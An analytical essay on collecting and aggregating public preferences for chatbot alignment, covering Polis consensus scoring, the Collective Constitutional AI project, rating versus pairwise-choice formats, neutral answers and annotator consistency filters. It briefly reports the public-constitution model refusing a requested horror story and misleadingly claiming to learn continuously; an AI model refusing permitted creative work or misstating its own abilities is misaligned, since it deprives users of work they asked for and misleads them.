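Suppose Polis has sorted participants into a group of 90 and a group of 10, and all of them have voted on two statements, X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in the group of 90 | 81 (90%) | 89 (99%) |
| Agree in the group of 10 | 8 (80%) | 4 (40%) |
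| Agree overall | 89% | **93%** |
| Product of the two shares | **0.72** | 0.396 |
| Product with the smoothing term | **0.67** | 0.41 |

Y has more supporters, but X has the higher group-aware consensus because most of the small group rejects Y. Small and colleagues intend the score to protect against this kind of majority rule. The two groups have equal weight despite their different sizes, so each member of the small one has more influence. If one of the ten switched from agreeing with X to disagreeing, the unsmoothed score would fall from 0.72 to 0.63, compared with 0.71 if one of the 90 switched.

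The ten can block a statement in this way, but they cannot get one selected if the others reject it. If all ten agree with a statement but only 18 of the other 90 do, its unsmoothed score is 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.20, and the ten cannot raise it further. This suits a search for common ground, but it keeps a minority's distinctive demands off the list. Rules for proportional selection would reserve some places for them.

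A minority has this protection only if the clustering identifies it as a group. Suppose the clustering instead splits the same hundred people, with the same votes, into two halves over some other issue, with five of the ten minority members in each half. Y then gets agreement from 47 of the 50 people in one half and 46 of the 50 in the other, for a score of 0.94 × 0.92 = 0.86. X gets 45 and 44, for a score of 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.79, so Y now wins.

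The number of groups also affects the scores. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.59 if there are five. The same cutoff may therefore be stricter in a consultation with more groups.

### Which statements people see

A lively Polis conversation contains more statements than most people will read, so the software has to choose which to show. The Polis team calls this comment routing. The choice is random, but some statements have better odds than others. Small and colleagues give the weight of each statement as:

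[agree share × (1 − pass share) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 2^(3 − votes/5))]²

The agree and pass shares are smoothed estimates across all participants. Extremity is high for statements that help to place people on the map, and these statements tend to be divisive. The last factor favours new statements. It is 9 for a statement with no votes, 2 after 15 votes and close to 1 after 30.

Squaring the whole expression makes differences in popularity count heavily. If two statements are otherwise equal, one with 80% agreement is four times as likely to appear next as one with 40%, and 64 times as likely as one with 10%. A statement that few participants support will therefore collect votes slowly once it is no longer new, unless its extremity makes up for its low support. With fewer votes, its score is less certain.

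Pass votes also make a statement less likely to be shown, on the theory that people pass when a statement is unclear or irrelevant. *Comment Routing*, in the Computational Democracy Project's documentation for Polis, mentions a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language. If they do, routing would show the statements that require the most knowledge to fewer people.

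At any given moment the weights are the same for everyone, so Polis doesn't steer statements towards their likely supporters. Timing can still distort the count, because early statements collect more votes and early participants never see later statements unless they return. If early participants differ from later ones, the people who voted on one statement may differ from those who voted on another. Small and colleagues call their formula "somewhat ad hoc", and Grossi treats the choice of what to show next as an unsolved problem because researchers haven't settled what would make that choice best for a discussion.

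### Recruiting a public to write a constitution

Collective Constitutional AI was a joint project of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which had already used Polis for other public consultations on AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe the project produced the first language model trained on principles from the public. Claude itself relied on a constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together. Anthropic's 2023 blog post about the project, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists the judgment calls the team made.

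A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools could not balance the sample by race. Candidates also had to have read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. The team added this filter because people in pilot studies without it were often confused and submitted off-topic statements.

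The sample is probably more representative of Americans who were already following AI than of Americans in general, because the filter required people to have both read about AI and discussed it. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of one product is a looser requirement.

Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own, and according to the instructions, they could stop after 40. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Both Anthropic and Huang et al. report an average of 34 votes per person, but these totals give averages of 38 per person and 34 per submitted statement. After moderation, 275 statements remained, so the average participant voted on no more than about 14% of them.

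### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Before any participant arrived, the team chose 21 seed statements, taking seven from Anthropic's own constitution and writing the other 14 to cover a range of opinions. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the first voters were especially likely to see them. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear in the final constitution, alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants did vote for these nine statements, which make up only a small part of the final list. The seeds may also have influenced what participants wrote, since the team included them as examples of suitable statements.

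The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions alone, using criteria set in advance, and removed about three quarters of them. It rejected duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, statements too badly phrased to understand, and requests it considered irrelevant or technically impossible. It reworded some statements so that it could keep them. Many of these decisions were routine, but others removed real opinions about AI. For example, the moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because chatbots in 2023 couldn't do so. As a result, nobody could vote on whether an AI system should report its users.

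Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups, the minimum it can report. The team then ranked the public's statements by group-aware consensus and added the highest-scoring ones to the public's constitution until it contained 95 distinct ideas, the number the team had counted in Anthropic's constitution. The team wanted to keep the length similar because it didn't know how well the training method would work with a very different list.

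This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. With two groups, a statement could reach that score with about 85% agreement in each, but not if estimated agreement in either group was below 72%. The median score was 0.70, so the cutoff fell near the middle of the list. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement had at most about 139, and a rough calculation suggests that chance alone could easily move a score near the cutoff by 0.05 in either direction. A different sample of the same size might therefore have produced a noticeably different constitution. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and giving those with higher scores more weight in training.

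The consensus rule also removed the questions on which people disagreed. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to enter the constitution. None of the eight seeds the team had tagged as potentially controversial appears in its original wording, though one principle discourages conspiracy theories. The model still has to respond when users raise a contested question that the list leaves out. Its response will depend on its other principles and on the rest of its training, which the participants did not vote on.

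Three team members then merged similar statements by hand so that repeated ideas would not gain extra weight, and settled disagreements by discussion. Some ideas were repeated only because participants had not seen each other's statements. However, Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and is unsure whether it made the right choice.

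The last step was to turn statements about what the AI should do into instructions for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This rewording can alter the meaning. Someone who agrees that an AI should be respectful may have a minimum standard in mind, but the instruction always favours the more respectful answer, even if both are respectful enough.

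The result was a list of 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* compares with the company's own 58. The team judged that roughly half of the concepts overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often encouraged good behaviour than warned against bad. Some of the company's principles, such as the one against giving medical advice, had no close match in the public's list.

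### Results for the trained model

The team trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, here called the public and standard models. It tested them on language understanding and school mathematics, and had human raters chat with two models at once and choose the better reply. It then calculated Elo scores, a type of rating also used in chess, from 500 comparisons for each pair of models. It set the score of Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, to zero.

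| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (accuracy) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (accuracy) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm-related score (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models were practically equal in ability and helpfulness. Huang and colleagues call the gap in the last row barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant differences. Huang and colleagues also label that row's score "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better on it.

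The clearest difference was in social bias. On a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories. The drop was especially large for disability. This fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, but the experiment didn't test the effect of any single principle. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

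On a test based on opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model more often declining to give an opinion, probably because the public's principles called for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to stay out of political arguments even when they take sides, so a model can follow their principles without giving answers that match their opinions.

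Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the standard model declined to take a view. Examples chosen this way show that the constitutions could affect behaviour, but not how often they did.

None of the tests measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same set of prompts, since some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to those prompts. The models' similar results on most tests therefore don't show that public input has little effect on a model.

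### What an agree vote leaves out

Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares of agree and disagree votes. The median was 0.25, the score a principle would get if, for example, 80% agreed, 5% disagreed and the rest passed. They suggest that public participation in AI could therefore transcend partisan divides. But they did not break down the votes by demographic group, and many of the principles, such as being truthful or kind, are as easy to endorse as the attributes on PRISM's sliders.

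An agree vote also doesn't record how much a principle matters to the voter. In the public constitution, "Choose the response that is least scary" has the same status as a principle against threatening humanity. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave all statements equal weight, although some were probably more important to people than others. In 2021, Small and colleagues were planning to let Polis users mark a statement as important to them.

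Separate votes also don't settle conflicts between principles, such as being helpful and not being scary. When a researcher asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the standard model told one. Participants who supported the principle against being scary may not have meant to rule out horror stories. In another exchange, the public model claimed to learn and improve continuously, in line with a principle that favours signs of learning from mistakes. The claim was at best misleading, which conflicts with the same constitution's repeated calls for truthfulness.

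The team included each principle independently and left such trade-offs to the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that future projects show participants examples of model behaviour, let them discuss the principles, or ask them to judge particular cases.

Anthropic also considered asking people to choose between principles using All Our Ideas, a website that shows two statements at a time and asks which one people prefer. It built a prototype but abandoned the plan at the last minute. Small and colleagues consider that format better than Polis for ranking ideas that most people already support. The format would have shown whether participants generally cared more about helpfulness or about avoiding scary content, but perhaps not whether they thought a chatbot should tell a horror story to someone who asks for one.

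## Choosing, ranking and rating the same answers

Showing participants an actual horror story would be more concrete than giving them a principle about scary content, but organisers would still have to decide how participants should judge the story. In a two-way choice, participants see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of calling them equal. In a full ranking, they put all the answers in order. In a separate rating, they see one answer at a time and score it, for example from 1 to 7.

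Choosing, ranking and rating require different kinds of thinking. Someone who has no idea what score a poem deserves may still know which of two poems they prefer. But comparing five answers two at a time takes ten choices, and one person's choices can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), just as a group's can. Ranking the five answers settles all ten pairs at once and avoids circularity. Ratings also avoid circularity, but a participant who rates answers one at a time doesn't see what else the model could have written.

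An analyst can compare the formats by converting ratings into choices. An answer rated 5 counts as chosen over an answer rated 4, and two answers rated 5 count as a tie. If people had a fixed opinion of each answer and both formats recorded it, the converted ratings would mostly match the direct choices.

### Ratings against two-way choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the same answers in 500 pairs and chose between the two in each pair. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgments. They also had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, do both tasks, and compared its results on 42,000 pairs.

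The formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for the human workers and 58% for the AI annotator. (The paper's introduction gives the two figures the other way round, but the detailed results support this order.)

| Result for a pair of answers | Human workers | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats give opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

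Most of the disagreement therefore comes from pairs that tied in one format but not the other. Opposite winners were much rarer. But among the pairs for which both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for the AI annotator, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The number of ties depended heavily on the design. Workers choosing between two answers were told to use the "equally good/bad" option sparingly, but nothing discouraged them from giving two answers the same score. Ties made up 30.9% of the human results from choices and 40.8% of those from ratings. GPT-3.5 had no tie option in the two-way task. It picked an answer, then picked again with the order reversed, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its pick changed, which happened with 47.1% of pairs. A human tie means that people judged two answers to be equal, but many of GPT-3.5's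 ties mean that its pick depended on which answer came first, so the two headline figures, though close, don't measure quite the same thing.

The human disagreement rate of 59.4% also includes ordinary disagreement between people, because different workers used the two formats. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's two-way choices with the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the two formats agree 63.1% of the time (40.6 + 45.0 / 2), so workers who used different formats disagreed about as much as workers who used the same one. Combined judgments should be steadier than one person's, so the format probably still had some effect, but the 59.4% greatly overstates that effect. Differences between people can't explain the AI annotator's result, since the same model did both tasks. In a smaller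 test, GPT-4 had a disagreement rate of 50%.

One of the researchers' two explanations for the conflicts is that many of the answers were close in quality. The human ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats produced the same winner, and by 1.28 when they produced opposite winners. When answers are that close, a small shift in what people pay attention to can change the result.

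The task itself may cause such a shift. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people peeling something. Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people who chose between the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them said it turned the task into a riddle while the other answer was "kind of boring". But when people rated each answer on its own, the longer one got 2, 1 and 2, with raters citing the rules it broke, and the shorter one got 4, 4 and 5. Seeing the answers side by side seems to have drawn people's attention to the differences between them, while an answer shown alone was easier to check against the instructions.

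Another test supports this explanation. The researchers showed annotators both answers together but asked them to rate each one instead of choosing between them. After conversion, these ratings still disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so seeing the alternative may have changed the ratings, although some of the disagreement must again be noise. Length is an unlikely cause. Longer answers earned higher ratings in PRISM, but here the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

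The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices between pairs of answers. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and the researchers kept each reward model's highest-scoring one. Human workers then compared these answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows the gain in win rate over an Alpaca answer picked at random.

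| How people evaluated the answers | System built from ratings | System built from choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way choices | +5.3 points | **+11.2 points** |
| Separate ratings | **+5.0 points** | +4.3 points |

The system built from choices clearly did better when evaluated by choices, while the system built from ratings led by only 0.7 points when evaluated by ratings, which could easily be chance. The pattern was clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model. The system built from ratings then led by 5.7 points when GPT-3.5 gave ratings and trailed by 3.4 when it made choices. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into choices before training, which suggests that it came from differences in the judgments rather than from the training method. A developer who uses two-way choices to both train and test a model may therefore get a flattering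 result.

### What to do with neutral answers

Bansal and colleagues dropped ties when they trained on two-way choices, because the standard method uses only pairs with a winner. When they calculated win rates, they gave each side half a point for a tie. Both practices are common, and they can produce very different reports of the same data.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes work with community organisations in Montréal on AI in city planning. One project, LIVS, collected preferences about computer-generated images of public spaces and used them to tune an image model. In a later evaluation with 2,100 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's image 700 times and were neutral 1,100 times, which leaves 300 for the untuned baseline.

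| Treatment of the 1,100 neutral answers | Tuned model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Report them separately (52.4% neutral) | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| Give half to each side | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Drop them | 70.0% | 30.0% |

All three rows are correct, but a reader who sees only the last would think the tuning had been a great success. The first row shows that most comparisons gave no reason to prefer either model.

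Dropping neutral judgments would also affect training. The usual reward model assumes that an answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is its score minus the other answer's. If all 2,100 comparisons had concerned the same two answers, splitting the neutral judgments evenly would give an estimated gap of ln(1,250 / 850) = 0.39. Dropping them would give ln(700 / 300) = 0.85, more than twice as large.

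Mushkani reads a neutral answer as evidence that the comparison doesn't support a clear order, either because the criterion depends on context or because an image doesn't show enough to judge by. That is a reasonable default, but a neutral answer can also mean that both options are good, that both are bad, or that the participant has stopped paying attention. A single neutral button can't distinguish these cases, and a chatbot developer needs to, because the model can use either answer if people find both acceptable, but the developer needs new candidates if they find both unacceptable. The 52.4% figure is weak evidence about chatbots, since people may find it harder to choose between two pictures of a street than between an answer and a refusal.

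### Four ballots from the same people

A cleaner test of format has the same people answer the same question in several ways. Kunz, Banaie and colleagues (2023), in *VoteLab*, describe such an experiment, which they ran online in 2021 to try out their software for voting studies. The 120 participants answered four questions about COVID-19, each with five options, on four kinds of ballot:

- a single choice
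- an approval ballot with three levels, worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point
- a score for each option in six steps from 0 to 1
- a modified Borda count, in which people rank as many options as they like and give each option more points if they rank more of them

The table shows the winner on each ballot and, in brackets, its lead over the runner-up in percentage points. The lead is the difference in share of votes for the single choice and in share of all points awarded for the other ballots. Shares of points tend to be closer together than shares of votes.

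| Question | Single choice | Three-level approval | Scores | Modified Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest concern about vaccines | Side effects (8.5) | Misuse by governments and companies (0.1) | Misuse (2.2) | Discrimination (0.3) |
| Who should get intensive care | Those who haven't damaged their own health (0.1) | The oldest (0.5) | The youngest (1.3) | The youngest (0.7) |
| Most effective protection | Hand washing (47.1) | Hand washing (0.7) | Hand washing (3.7) | Hand washing (5.0) |
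| Worst effect of lockdown | Mental distress (5.5) | Mental distress (0.9) | Mental distress (0.6) | Economic damage (0.7) |

Two of the questions, on intensive care and vaccines, have three different winners, but the vaccine question provides better evidence. In a group of 120, one person's single choice accounts for about 0.8 percentage points. On intensive care, the single-choice lead was smaller than that and the other leads were also narrow, so the change of winner may mean only that opinion was almost evenly split. On vaccines, side effects had a comfortable lead as people's single greatest concern but came fourth of five on the approval ballot. Many people seem to have put side effects first, while concerns about misuse and discrimination had wider support but were less often people's first choice.

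Different ballot formats can produce the same winner by very different margins. Hand washing took 62.9% of the single choices, but on the approval ballot it received 22.4% of the points, against 21.7% for physical distancing, 20.6% for a healthy lifestyle and 20.4% for masks. Judging by the approval ballot, participants thought the four measures were about equally worthwhile, but they could name only one on the single-choice ballot.

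Kunz and colleagues found that the ballots agreed more about unpopular options than about popular ones. In three of the four questions, the same option came last on every ballot. If this holds more widely, a consultation could be more reliable for ruling out a chatbot behaviour than for finding the best one. But four questions and one small group are weak evidence for that. The participants also answered each question repeatedly, so they may have remembered their earlier answers and tried to match them.

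### Conflicting values within one person

Even a careful person's answers can change with the ballot format. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, start from the idea that a person can hold several values that all carry authority but don't always produce a single order of preference. They call this internal pluralism and identify two reasons why it fits badly with choices between two options.

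Some values apply across many decisions, but a choice between two answers covers only one case. For example, a participant might want a chatbot to treat two political parties alike when users ask for jokes about their leaders.

| | Jokes about Q's leader | Refuses to joke about Q's leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Jokes about P's leader** | Acceptable | Unfair |
| **Refuses to joke about P's leader** | Unfair | Acceptable |

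The organisers show the participant a request for a joke about P's leader and two candidate answers, a joke and a refusal. The participant objects only to the chatbot treating P's and Q's leaders differently. To choose, they would need to know how it would answer the same request about Q's leader, and the question doesn't include that. If they pick at random, the analyst will conclude that they don't mind either way. The developer might then train a chatbot that jokes about one leader and refuses to joke about the other.

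Flanigan and Si prove that no number of two-way choices about single cases would reveal the most strongly pattern-dependent of these values, even to an analyst who suspected that they existed. Others leave some trace, but an analyst who assumes that people judge each case separately will misread it. Flanigan and Si's examples of pattern-dependent values include equal treatment and the wish that a rule should not harm protected groups disproportionately. The Moral Machine's creators argued that people who wanted the car to ignore age could have chosen without regard to it. The proof weakens this argument, because someone who did so on principle would leave the same data as someone who didn't care about age.

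Values can also conflict within a single case. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a runaway trolley will hit either the participant's mother or a thousand other people. Concern for family and concern for numbers are both strong here, so the participant may be unable to give an answer they would stand by. Choosing whether to spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is also hard, but only because there is no reason to spare either. A forced choice records a preference in both cases, and the usual statistical models treat the hesitation as random error around a small difference in score. Flanigan and Si show that these models correspond to a special case of their own model, in which every value applies case by case and conflict has no separate effect on behaviour.

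They then simulated a learning algorithm that selects questions and estimates a person's values from the answers. In some runs, the simulated people resolved conflicts in ways the algorithm didn't assume, such as always deferring to one value, leaning towards one side or answering at random. Accuracy fell sharply on some measures and modestly on others. In other runs, the simulated people could report that they were undecided, and the algorithm needed considerably fewer questions, even when one response covered both conflict and indifference. An undecided answer shows that the person is near the point of balance, which a forced choice conceals.

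The finding is a good reason to keep neutral answers, but it comes from simulated people whose indecision followed the researchers' own model. Real participants may press "undecided" because it is quicker. The work also deals with learning one person's values, mostly in settings simpler than conversation.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about their priorities directly, in text and structured questions, and using the answers to interpret their choices. Evidence from PRISM gives this only limited support, since its sliders for general attributes did not detectably help to predict people's choices. More specific priorities, such as equal treatment of political parties, might predict them better.

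### Answers without opinions

Unstable answers can also come from people who have no opinion on the question. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly related. Many seemed to have given an answer just because someone had asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

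Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that AI developers have neglected this problem. They say developers should check whether people's answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine the answers. They distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with cases from PRISM in which one person rated the same answer from the same model more than once.

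| Type | What it means | Ratings by one person (1 to 100) | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
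| Measurement artefact | The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Repair the task or screen participants |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it |

Organisers can test whether a person's answers are consistent in four ways. They can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of two answers, or ask several questions about the same value. A person with a stable preference should answer in much the same way each time.

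None of these tests detects when people understand a question differently. If one participant takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still answer consistently. Their disagreement then reflects the wording of the question and may be mistaken for a difference in values.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of closely similar items rated by the same person, and in 136 of these pairs (19.9%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer, and in 44 of those the same model had written it both times. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. Because they selected cases in which the ratings differed, these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

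The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, or questions of fact. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and none of those counted as a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues maintain that non-attitudes are a particular danger on questions of value. Decades of survey research support this claim, but their own PRISM cases don't demonstrate it. Some of the swings may also have a simpler explanation, because PRISM's participants rated up to four opening answers together. A friendly greeting could score 100 beside three poor replies and much less beside a better one.

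Their second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to the questions a developer might put to the public. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

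The rate varied by subject, from 5.0% for a pair of requests about the education of a bank's executives to 22.2% for a pair about finding security flaws in software and 24.2% for the reactor requests. People may be more sensitive to wording when they lack the technical knowledge to judge a request. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a participant could reasonably disagree. For example, one version of the reactor request was about ignoring alarms, while the other was about maximising power output, which may sound more like an engineer's ordinary goal.

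### Filtering out inconsistent participants

If some answers are empty, an obvious remedy is to remove the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

Their more detailed results support smaller claims. On average, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall mean by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and judged the request harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only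 from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The researchers don't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%, and they give no margin of error for them.

There is a more basic difficulty with what the filter measures. It doesn't use repeated answers. Instead, the researchers sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

Inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

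A ratio well below 1 means that a person rates the requests in a theme more alike than a random selection of requests. The researchers interpret this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near or above 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But requests within a theme differ, and some may deserve different ratings.

Two hypothetical annotators each rate half of all the requests 10 and the other half 90, so random sets of their ratings have an average variance of 40² = 1,600. Both rate five requests about drugs, of which two ask for safety information and three ask for help with poisoning someone. One annotator gives all five a 90, so the variance and the ratio are both 0, the best possible result. The other gives the safety questions 10 and the poisoning requests 90. The variance is 1,920 and the ratio is 1.2, which the researchers would interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.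 Yet this annotator has drawn a sensible distinction and might give the same ratings a month later.

A filter based on this ratio could therefore remove people with considered views because they distinguish between cases. It would also tilt the result towards higher harm ratings, because annotators with higher ratios tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. That may be right, because if most requests in the data deserve high ratings, careless answers would pull a person's average down towards the middle of the scale. But the same correlation would appear if permissive people made more exceptions within each theme. The data don't show which explanation is correct, and under the second one the filter would suppress a legitimate minority position.

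In the study, age, sex, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency. The remaining annotators could therefore look just as diverse as before but be stricter on average, and checking the demographics of the people removed would not reveal this.

Filters based on real repetition would avoid confusing themes with requests, but they too would remove people whose views are genuine but unsettled. Someone who prefers an answer in three out of four settings still has a preference, though a weak one, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers can defensibly train on it. They also acknowledge that an observer cannot tell a non-attitude from a very unstable constructed preference by the ratings alone. The people who waver on a hard question may include those who see the merits of both sides, and information or discussion might help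 them decide. Removing them leaves the decision to people who were sure from the start. The researchers say it is still an open question whether any such filtering improves the resulting models.

Organisers can take less drastic measures, such as offering an "unsure" option, giving unstable answers less weight instead of discarding them, or publishing results with and without them. They can also repeat a few items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

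They also advise repeating 15 to 20 items per person to estimate that person's consistency reliably. At the repeat rates they recommend, this requires roughly 190 to 400 answers from each participant, which is feasible for paid annotators but not for most public consultations. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants cast about 38 votes each, enough for two or three repeats. Organisers of a similar project couldn't reliably identify inconsistent individuals, but they could pool the repeats from all participants to find which principles people tend to change their minds about.

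## Recording how strongly people care

Repeating a question can also show how strongly someone feels about it. A person who picks the same answer nine times out of ten probably has a stronger preference than one who picks it six times out of ten. Most consultations ask each question only once, so their organisers either lack this information or ask for it directly, through ratings or by giving people a limited number of votes to allocate.

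### The cost of not knowing

Economists use the word "utility" for the benefit a person gets from an outcome, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst who knew everyone's utilities could calculate how much an aggregation rule gives up:

Loss ratio = highest average utility available / average utility of the option the rule selects

A ratio of 1 means that the rule selected the best option. A rule's distortion is the highest ratio it can produce in any population. In the invented group of one hundred, the single choice selected A, which had a mean rating of 3.85, although C had 5.60. That ratio is 1.45, and it can be much higher in other populations.

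If people always vote for the option they prefer, their votes don't show whether they care deeply or are almost indifferent. Suppose 51 of 100 people get a utility of 0.01 from option X and nothing from Y, while the other 49 get 1 from Y and nothing from X. X wins a majority vote with an average utility of 0.0051, although Y's average is 0.49, about 96 times as much. If the 51 got only half as much from X, the ratio would double, but every vote would stay the same.

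Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how large this loss can be when developers train a chatbot on people's choices between answers. They assume that people sometimes choose the answer they like less, and do so more often when the two are close. In this version of the Bradley-Terry model, each person follows the formula:

P(chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(x) − u(y))))

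Here u is that person's utility and β measures how reliably they choose the answer they prefer. As an illustration, Gölz and colleagues suppose that someone comparing the best possible answer with the worst would pick the worst 1% of the time. This makes β about 4.6.

| Difference in utility | Chance of choosing the preferred answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 99% |

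An analyst who knows β can use the table in reverse. If one person compares the same two answers many times and picks the first in 91% of cases, the difference in utility must be about 0.5. But this works only if the person makes a fresh decision each time. Someone who remembers their first choice and repeats it will look equally certain whatever the difference is.

### Pooling one choice from each person

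Developers usually pool the choices of many people, each of whom may judge a given pair only once. Suppose 1,000 people compare a plain-language answer to a medical question with a technical one. For 187 of them, only the plain answer is useful, so it has a utility of 1 and the technical answer has a utility of 0. The other 813 get little from either, with a utility of 0.1 from the technical answer and 0 from the plain one.

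With β at 4.6, each of the 187 has a 99% chance of choosing the plain answer and each of the 813 has a 39% chance, so the plain answer should win almost exactly half the choices. But its average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for the technical answer. The developer would expect the same tally from 1,000 people who didn't care at all, or from a population in which 187 people needed the technical answer and 813 slightly preferred the plain one. Adding participants wouldn't distinguish these three populations, because each would still split about evenly.

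The information is lost because the chance of choosing an answer doesn't rise in proportion to the strength of the preference. Raising utility from 0 to 0.1 adds 11 percentage points to the chance, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds less than one point. The pooled result therefore gives too much weight to slight preferences and too little to strong ones. Halpern and colleagues explain that average utility can be recovered reliably from such data only if the relationship is linear.

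Standard preference training behaves like a Borda count because it fits a single Bradley-Terry formula to everyone's choices, as if one person had made them all. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out this link in 2023, but the mathematics is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the argument has three steps:

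1. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.
2. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of opponents.
3. The answers' scores must therefore be in the same order as their actual average win rates, which are their Borda scores.

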